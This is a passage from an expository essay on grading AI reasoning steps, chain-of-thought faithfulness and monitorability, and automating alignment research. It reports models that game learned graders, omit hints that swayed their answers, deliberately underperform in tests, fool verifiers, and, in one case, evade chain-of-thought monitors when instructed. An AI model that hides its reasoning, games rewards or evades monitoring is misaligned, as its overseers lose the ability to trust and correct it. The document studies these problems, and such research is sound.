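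In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in solutions to the high-school competition problems of MATH. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on these labels was better at picking a correct solution from a set of candidates than one trained on final answers, and that its lead grew with the number of candidates. With its help, the system solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems. The experiment used step scores to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it could not show how such training would change how a model searches.

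OpenAI told its labellers that a step could count as good even if it went in the wrong direction, provided a smart person might reasonably have tried it, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step grading to subjects beyond mathematics, also accepts a wrong direction "as long as it represents a logical approach". OpenAI's labellers had to mark a step as bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it, which favoured tidy exposition. In the second phase of the project, they also stopped at the first error, so they did not judge how the model recovered from it.

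### The safety case

Many supporters of process supervision care more about safety than about test scores. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They start by observing that people often trust something because they understand how it works, even without having seen the results of many similar attempts. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it was made of well-understood parts and followed a well-understood plan for deployment.

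Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems to earn trust in the same way. They define a process-based system as one that breaks a task into pieces people can understand, with people supervising the reasoning in each piece. They expect this to help with tasks whose results arrive too late or too rarely to train on, such as forecasts over several decades, government policy and alignment research. People can demonstrate and grade the short pieces of reasoning that go into choosing a thirty-year policy, even though nobody can run the policy ten thousand times and reward the best attempts.

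Their other argument is about cheating. Developers cannot fully specify what they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. It may be easier for a sufficiently capable system to corrupt the measurement than to do the task, for example by tampering with sensors or misleading the people who report results. Uesato and colleagues give the milder example of an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If graders instead judge each action on its merits, training does not reward the assistant for later changes in users' preferences.

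Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that past results count against their approach. Researchers first built vision and language systems out of meaningful parts, then replaced them with networks trained end to end, which worked much better. OpenAI hoped that mathematics would be an exception. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Step labels had improved performance, so OpenAI described the tax in this case as negative, though it did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

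Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the tax to be very high. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), he examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI. In this version, an AI thinks in isolation and proposes one step. People sometimes grade the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses only that grade. Byrnes agrees that this would stop developers from accidentally rewarding harmful actions that happened to produce good results. But he points out that each proposal results from hidden thinking, which may have lasted for hours, so the graders see a list of sensible steps and none of what happened between them.

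Byrnes also doubts that such an AI could achieve much. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. This may be what the project needs, but a grader could not tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Proposals to gather information are especially hard to grade, because their value depends on what information the AI lacks. Other good steps, like AlphaGo's move 37, may have reasons that no grader can follow. Byrnes warns that he has in mind a different type of AI from language models, and that his conclusions may not carry over to them.

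His examples are actions in the world, but searching for a proof also involves gathering information. A mathematician may try a method mainly to see how it fails, and a grader who looks at that step alone may see only a bad idea.

### Scoring the discovery of Carleman's inequality

The route to Pólya's weights makes the problem concrete. Suppose a model's chain of thought contains the following steps, and the last one is a complete and valid proof:

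1. The model uses AM–GM to bound each geometric mean by a plain average.
2. It adds up the averages and gets an infinite bound.
3. It works out that AM–GM is loose when the numbers are very unequal.
4. It supposes that aₖ = 1/k, which the theorem excludes, and sees that factors growing like k would make the numbers equal.
5. It chooses weights that grow at this rate and make the final sum simple.
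6. It writes out the proof.

A strict grader of correctness passes steps 1 to 3, because everything in them is true, and fails step 4, because it contradicts the theorem's assumption that the sum is finite. Uesato and colleagues also labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and under that convention the valid proof in step 6 fails as well. Their definition of a major mistake penalized exploration further, because it included any step that a solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Step 1 fits that definition, so an annotator who applied it literally would mark all six steps incorrect.

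Outcome supervision treats the discovery better. The proof is valid, so every step gets the same reward, including the failed attempt and the false assumption. But this means step 4 gets the same reward as a sentence that repeats the question. The model can only learn that step 4 mattered by making many attempts, and only if those with such a step succeed more often than those without one.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose to reward each step for how much it improves the chance of success. They estimate this chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution many times from the same point. If Q is the share of its attempts that reach the right answer, then

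reward for a step = Q after the step − Q before the step

They add this to the usual outcome reward. The table applies all three rules to the six steps, using invented figures for a prover that starts with a 20% chance of success.

| Step | Correctness label | Outcome reward | Chance of success after step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain averages | Correct | 1 | 15% | −5 |
| 2. Infinite bound | Correct | 1 | 20% | +5 |
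| 3. Cause of the failure | Correct | 1 | 35% | +15 |
| 4. Excluded case | Incorrect | 1 | 75% | +40 |
| 5. Choice of weights | Incorrect | 1 | 90% | +15 |
| 6. Written proof | Incorrect | 1 | 100% | +10 |

Correctness labels penalise step 4, which helped most in finding the proof, but the progress rule gives it the largest reward. Step 1 loses a little reward because it leads the prover down a blocked path, and step 2 regains it by exposing the failure. With a different prover, the failed attempt might lose more reward, or none. Setlur and colleagues defend tolerating such steps because a model may need "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" to find an answer. They would reward a step that makes progress even when the whole attempt fails.

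They measure the change in Q because its level can be misleading. Suppose one step starts from a strong position and lowers the chance of success by 5 points, while another starts from a weak position and raises it by 20. Scoring steps only by the level of Q may still rank the harmful step higher.

The choice of prover also matters. Every change would be close to zero for a prover that had memorised Pólya's proof, because it would succeed from any starting point, and exactly zero for one that could never prove the inequality. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for provers between these extremes, and found that even a weaker model can help train a stronger one. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than training with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was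 more than 6% higher.

### Marking an assumption as a heuristic

A defender of correctness labels can reply that step 4 is an error only if the model words it badly. The model would be wrong to say that the numbers in the theorem are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but it could correctly say that the products k·aₖ are all equal when aₖ = 1/k, the borderline case that the theorem excludes. A grader can accept this as a heuristic as long as the proof does not rely on it, which is how number theorists already treat Cramér's random primes.

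The reply is sound, and graders who adopted it would stop penalising step 4. They would also need to check the final proof separately, or a model could avoid a penalty for any unsupported claim by calling it a heuristic. But the change would only remove a penalty. The model might also remark that the numbers 1, 1/4, 1/9, … have a finite sum. This remark is true and harmless but does nothing to suggest the weights, and it would get the same label as step 4.

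Labellers following OpenAI's instruction to credit what a smart person might try could tell these two remarks apart by relying on their own sense of what is promising, which is the judgement that written proofs leave out. Their labels might teach a model some of that judgement, but only if the labellers have it. Someone who can check competition answers may not know which borderline case is worth considering in a research problem.

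### The turn towards outcomes

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists step rewards among the approaches that did not work well enough to use. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct. Labels from other models were not reliable enough, and human labels would not scale. DeepSeek also expected reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores from a learned grader without reasoning any better. Developers then have to keep retraining the grader, which makes training more expensive and complicated. None of these reasons concerns the difference between discovery and presentation. Setlur and colleagues had noted earlier that automatic step rewards improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning.

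In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed reward hacking when they trained a model to raise the combined step scores for each solution. The scores rose, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. They therefore base the reward on an automatic check of the answer whenever that check can distinguish between attempts, and use step scores only when every attempt fails.

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, which is common on hard problems. On one difficult collection, a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 79.2% of the problems, and one pass through training lowered this only to 77.5%.

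VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. The failed first attempt at Carleman's inequality would therefore share the credit for the good ideas that followed. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for the larger one. However, the step grader gave low scores to many correct solutions, and it became less reliable as problems got harder, even though the method depends on it most for hard problems.

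### When outcomes can replace step labels

Outcome rewards contain more information about steps than they seem to. If each student in an exam answers a different selection of questions and the school publishes only total marks, one can work out how much each question was worth, given enough totals. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. Its procedure takes attempts with only a total reward, finds the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, and then trains as if those step rewards had been given.

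They prove that, apart from a constant and a term for the desired confidence, the error in estimating how well a strategy performs is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log M / N)

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, N is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidate rules for rewarding steps, and C measures how well the data covers the strategy. If solutions become ten times longer and nothing else changes, the guarantee requires a thousand times as many attempts. That is a lot, but it is far better than exponential growth, which many researchers had assumed was unavoidable. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step supervision works better in practice, the cause probably lies in the training methods and not in a lack of information.

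The result holds only if the true rule for rewarding steps is among the candidates and the total is the sum of the step rewards. The data must also contain the steps that a better strategy would take. C is the largest ratio of how often that strategy takes a step in a given situation to how often the step appears in the data for that situation. If a good strategy takes a step in half of its attempts and the data contains it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. If the data never contains the step, there is no guarantee.

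This last condition is hard for language models to meet. C stays small when different attempts pass through the same situations, as when many students answer the same exam question. But researchers usually define a language model's situation as everything it has written so far, as Setlur and colleagues do. Two attempts with different opening lines then never share a later situation, even if both reach the same lemma. C becomes as large as the ratio for whole attempts, which Jia and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their theorem shows that missing step labels are not in themselves a barrier, but it does not guarantee that outcome rewards will lead a model to an idea as rare as (n+1)ⁿ.

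Jia and colleagues also prove that progress, meaning the change in the chance of success under any strategy, is a valid reward for a step, whereas rewarding the chance itself can lead training to a worse result. This supports Setlur and colleagues' choice to reward progress. Their work on provers adds that models learn much faster from some valid rewards than from others.

Step rewards can still help small models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. It answered 63.73% of the test problems correctly when trained with rewards for steps alone, compared with 53.75% with rewards for answers alone. They rewarded steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, so the experiment rewarded a standard presentation. A valid solution by another route could lose marks for every intermediate number missing from the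 reference.

More correct answers did not come with better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues examined 45 problems and found that the chain of thought was logically well formed in 22% of cases when training rewarded only steps, and in 40% when it rewarded only answers. Their abstract describes the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid, but these figures suggest the opposite. That model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, perhaps because each matching calculation earned a reward whether or not the whole solution made sense. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward raised the share of well-formed reasoning to 60%. The percentages are rough because the sample is so small, but they are a reason not to assume that rewarding steps will produce coherent arguments.

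### Training graders to find gaps

Interest in grading reasoning returned when developers began to train models to write proofs, which have no final answer to check. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which includes a verifier, a model trained to list the faults in a proof written in ordinary language and score it 0, ½ or 1. A verifier rewarded only for the right score could earn that reward by giving a bad proof a low score, even if the faults it listed weren't real. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on that check.

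DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the model that writes proofs. That model was also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately, which encouraged it to fix faults before submitting a proof. Using a large amount of computation on each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier scores the whole proof, but it also lists faults, which show where the reasoning fails, much as step labels would.

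Step labels can also come from formal proofs. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a matching step in Lean. The models never saw Lean's output, so their mistakes were genuine. In one example, Lean accepted four steps and then rejected a fifth, which claimed without justification that a certain operation left an element x unchanged. The program labelled the first four sentences correct and the rest incorrect. The final collection has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps, none labelled by humans.

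Lean can also reject a sound idea because of a mistake in the formal version. When Claude Opus 5 checked 47 proofs that Lean had labelled incorrect, it found no mathematical error in 20 of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the types of failure that were mostly caused by formalisation. The remaining labels are still noisy, because Claude judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound in each of the two most common types of mathematical error.

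Even so, the Lean labels were useful. A small verifier with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of test proofs before training, in 60.3% after training on OpenAI's human labels, and in 74.7% after training on the Lean labels. Training on the Lean labels also made it better at choosing good proofs of Olympiad problems. On ProcessBench, an external test, it scored 74.9, while the verifier trained on human labels scored 83.0. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while Lean stops at any gap, which may explain part of the difference.

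The most common error in this collection is an unjustified assumption. It is right to penalise this in a finished proof, where authors should not assume what they have to show. A chain of thought needs a different standard, because supposing that aₖ = 1/k is also an unjustified assumption. A developer who used this kind of verifier to grade a model's rough work would again penalise step 4.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to judge steps without giving it step labels to learn from. In their method, TIPS, the model reads a solution, thinks about it in writing, labels each step and then says whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that last judgement. To get it right, the model usually has to find any faulty step, so it also gets better at labelling steps. One solution, for example,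 gives 0 raised to a huge power as 1, because any number to the power 0 is 1. A model that notices that this confuses the base with the exponent can reject both the step and the answer.

Training on about 3,200 solutions, each marked only right or wrong, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The method uses an effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022, when a reward model trained on answer labels agreed more with step labels than with the answer labels themselves.

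Fan and colleagues also work out when the method should fail. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The model's written thoughts must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the model's errors − uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known

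Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the model misjudges one solution in ten, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine whether the solution is right, the model's thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If half a bit of uncertainty about the solution would remain even with perfect step labels, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

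In school mathematics, a solution with no faulty steps nearly always reaches the right answer. This is less true for AI agents that search the web or use other tools, because an agent can act sensibly at every stage and still fail. TIPS helped less on agent tasks, raising the same model's average accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. In mathematical research, an approach may be hopeless even if every step is valid.

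### Judging a direction

Good evidence shows that training on graded steps and proofs can teach models to avoid invalid reasoning and to find gaps in written arguments. Both skills are valuable now that machines produce proofs faster than people can referee them. The evidence doesn't show that this training teaches models to choose an approach. Li and colleagues' system kept attacking the same obstacle in its work on the Grothendieck constant, but its calculations could have been correct throughout. If they were, a perfect grader of correctness would have given every session full marks.

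Progress rewards come closest to measuring direction, since a step that leads away from the solution lowers the chance of success. To estimate that chance for a competition problem, a prover can finish the solution from that step dozens of times and compare each answer with the known one. For an open problem, though, the prover may never succeed, and then every step scores zero. Even if it sometimes succeeded, repeating the rest of a project as long as Li and colleagues' from each decision would take far too much compute.

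A developer could train a model to predict progress on problems that are already solved and hope that its predictions carry over to open ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same blocked approach to two versions of a model, one trained with progress rewards and the other with outcome rewards alone, and seeing which abandons it sooner. They would also have to include difficult approaches that eventually work, because otherwise a model that gives up quickly on everything would pass.

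## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

A grader that scores reasoning steps can assess only what the model writes, which may not show how the model reached its answer. Although a chain of thought contains false starts and changes of plan, like a mathematician's notebook, it may be closer to a finished paper, which gives a valid route to a result that the author may have found another way. Researchers can partly settle the question by examining the model's internal calculations and rerunning the model from any line of its text.

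### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers followed a simple addition inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable ideas, and worked out which features influenced which. For 36 + 59 they found two calculations running side by side:

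1. One estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and gives a result near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. It works like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1 and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This method also gives 95, but it does not match the trace. The full paper, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, attributes the mismatch to the model learning to explain and to add in different ways. The model learned to explain addition by imitating what people write, which includes carrying, but it learned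 to add through many small changes to its parameters during training, which came with no description of the resulting method.

The model gave this account only after it had answered, so the account is not a chain of thought. A model that carries digits in writing before it answers can use what it has written. Anthropic also traced some working of that kind. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps were faithful, and the trace included finding the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. On another that required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted value. Mathematicians also work backwards from a result they expect and then write the proof forwards, but the proof has to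 be valid however they found it.

Earlier research found that models do arithmetic with many partial rules, or heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron (a single unit of the network) responds whenever the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such a heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on the problems it applied to, and by less on other problems.

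The models may have had little opportunity to use the schoolbook method of addition. Baeumel (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, notes that models write numbers from left to right, while carrying goes from right to left. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also produce a number such as 158 as a single token, so they can't write it out digit by digit. Models that use a separate token for each digit might add differently.

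### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

The carrying explanation is clear, but it is wrong about what the model did. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and legible if a reader can understand it. It is monitorable if a monitor, usually another model that reads the text, can use it to predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

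Monitorability does not require complete faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may leave out 2 × 2 = 4, but any monitor that has that fact available can still follow the calculation, just as a referee fills a routine gap in a proof. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI consider complete faithfulness too strict a standard for safety monitoring, and difficult or impossible to measure.

Checking whether a proof is valid requires a legible text, but not a faithful one. A reader who hopes to learn how to find such proofs needs a faithful account of at least the important choices. The carrying explanation would pass any check of its arithmetic, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the two calculations in the trace.

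### Whether models mention a hint

The most common test of faithfulness gives a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. In another experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

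Young repeated the main test on 12 models whose parameters are public. One type of hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. Models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers least often, in 35.5% of cases.

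These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Judging methods also gave different results on the same text. For the professor hint, a method that began by searching for keywords found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while a model asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint found it in 53.9%. The two methods can differ because a chain of thought can mention the professor without stating that the hint determined the answer.

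Mentions of hints were much more common in the models' working than in their answers. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This supports comparing the working to a notebook (Hersh's "back") and the answer to a paper (his "front"), although the search found no mention of the hint in about 12.5% of the chains of thought.

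### When a model has to write things down

A model doesn't need to write anything to choose a professor's suggested answer, so hint tests mainly measure whether it tends to report its reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this tendency from a model's need to write out its reasoning to do a task at all.

Their argument starts from how a transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, with results passing only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which it then reads as input. On long enough problems, the text is therefore part of the model's working memory. If a model can complete at most 50 steps in a row before writing a token, and a calculation has 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to pass intermediate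 results through its text at least 19 times.

Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as covert sabotage, would take enough planning for some of it to appear in the system's written reasoning. They do not claim that the text would reveal everything. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning or use words in a way that people cannot interpret, and some harmful actions need little thought.

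If the argument is right, written reasoning should reveal more on hard problems than on easy ones. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using probes, small programs trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probe could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The model kept writing as though it were working out an answer that it had in effect already settled on. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions with similar accuracy, but only 30% on difficult science questions, where more of the written reasoning was genuine. Sudden changes of mind in the text appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so "wait" was usually more than a habit of style in these two models.

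*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar result for 16 leading models on two easy tasks, judging the sentiment of reviews and solving school arithmetic problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. The share was higher for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. But a step can be unnecessary on an easy problem simply because the model could answer without it, so the result is weak evidence about long proofs.

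### Finding the step that mattered

Even when a chain of thought contains the decisive step, a reader may not recognise it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. While working on a competition geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally useful. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a sign error the model had made in placing the point, and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

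Du and colleagues estimated these chances by restarting the model 50 times from each step and counting how often it reached the same answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share, a measure similar to the progress rewards that Setlur and colleagues use in training. In the set used to test readers, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by clearly more than ten percentage points.

They then trained other models to find the important steps from the text alone. In solutions with wrong answers, 55–60% of the steps that these models ranked highest were important, close to the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. In solutions with correct answers, the figure was 8–16%, although the measurements allowed about 72%. Part of this gap may arise because wrong answers often appear suddenly at the very end, which makes the important step easy to guess.

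This makes it hard to use chains of thought as records of how a model found its answer. The text may include the point where the solution became likely, but neither a person nor another model can reliably identify it by reading. The experiments used small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may write more informative chains of thought. Like progress rewards, the measure also gives a score of zero to any lemma that the model would find on every attempt, even if the lemma is essential to the proof.

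### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention evaluations change a task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the text why the model's behaviour changed. Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which approach the model used. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something researchers can verify, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

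OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. There were exceptions, such as the models' poor results on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible. Du and colleagues saw a possible reason when they gave a small model questions from the same collection. The share of its responses with at least one step that mattered fell from 58% to 15% when the question came with a suggested answer, so most of the text in that case had no measurable effect on the outcome.

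Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, which is reassuring, but two runs are a small sample. OpenAI also compared models of different sizes at the same level of ability and found that a smaller model that wrote more was easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less, presumably because the larger model could do more computation between tokens. Choosing the smaller model takes more computing and sacrifices a little ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

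One result in the original study was partly a statistical error. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues explain that each case compared 30 attempts with an intervention and 30 without it. Even if the intervention does nothing, the behaviour will appear more often with it in about half of the cases by chance. The researchers had kept these cases and marked the monitor down for failing to find evidence of an effect that did not exist. They now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether there is an effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, too few valid cases remain late in training to report a score.

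Monitorability declined in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol.

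OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

The cause of the decline is disputed. Forkast attributes it to recurrent depth, which lets a model do more sequential work before it writes each token. This would weaken the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture. His 2025 paper had warned of both possibilities. As models become able to do more in their activations, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.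 OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Rewarding readable reasoning

Developers could respond by rewarding clearer reasoning, but the reward might change the text without changing the calculation behind it. Suppose a grader prefers chains of thought that read like good proofs. A model working on Carleman's inequality might recall Pólya's weights from its training text and write a derivation from the borderline case aₖ = 1/k. The grader would give the derivation full marks as a motivated proof, even though it misrepresents how the model found the weights. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for its style, length or valid steps could make it less faithful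 in this way.

Rewarding only correct answers also makes a model's solutions less legible. In 2024 Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to recover some of that legibility. They trained three models in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect ones that fool it. The verifier gets harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weaker reader can check.

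As training against a small verifier went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Text that is easy to read can therefore still mislead, so developers need the verifier as well as clear prose. The verifier scores only whether a solution is correct, not how the prover found it. The method therefore improves the written solution but leaves open whether it accurately shows how the model reached its answer.

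This suggests that developers could leave the chain of thought unrewarded, so that training doesn't push the model to make it look good, then ask for a separate explanation and grade that for validity and clarity. OpenAI already aims to avoid strong direct pressure on its models' chains of thought. Its experiments with follow-up questions also support keeping the chain of thought. When researchers asked a model whether it had used a hint, the chain of thought before the reply gave the monitor more information than the reply itself.

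The separation is imperfect because the same parameters produce both the working and the explanation. Training a model to write polished explanations may make its working more polished too. Unrewarded working can also become hard to read, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages showed. Korbak and colleagues think some kinds of process supervision might make models reason more safely. If so, a rule against ever supervising the chain of thought would exclude a useful tool.

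A separate explanation of a mathematical proof is valuable even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the result. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample helps readers whether or not Claude thought about multiplying polynomials. But an explanation of why a model deleted a file is useful only if it is true.

### Reading what the model did not write

People's accounts of their own thinking have some of the same faults. The mathematicians Carlson and Bloom observed dropped some ideas without writing them down, and authors present proofs in an order that hides how they found them. A mathematician who says "I just saw it" may know no more about what produced the idea than Claude knew about how it did addition.

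Outsiders have more ways to check a model's account of its reasoning than a mathematician's. Brain scans showed which regions were active while mathematicians judged a statement, but not what they were picturing. Researchers can partly read a model's activations and test their reading by changing them. Anthropic's researchers found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Researchers can also rerun a model from any line of its reasoning, as Du and colleagues did, but nobody can repeatedly return a mathematician such as Scholze to the middle of a proof to see which remark made the difference.

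These methods are still far from recovering how a model found a difficult theorem. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing captured only a fraction of the calculation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Probes are faster, but the one Boppana and colleagues used recovers only which answer a model is heading for, not how it gets there.

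## What this means for automating alignment research

Readers can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it, because Lean has checked it. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, often has nothing like Lean. AI companies are preparing to let AI do more of this research, and the omissions in written work may matter more here than in mathematics. The argument for this has four steps:

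1. A model can do without records of how people found their results if it can try ideas and a reliable check corrects it.
2. Some alignment research has no reliable check.
3. For that research, a model has to learn from what people have written down or from their judgements of its work.
4. People have written down little about how they do this research, and their judgements are often inconsistent.

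If all of this is right, AI will speed up the alignment research that a computer can score and will be least reliable on the rest. Mathematics supports the premise of this argument, though in the search for the Grothendieck constant, checking each step would not have shown that the system should give up on its first approach.

### Sorting research by how people can check it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a score improved. In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods settle much, so people have to judge arguments by thinking about them. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates,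 where he thinks people have a weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

These categories depend on how people check the work, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

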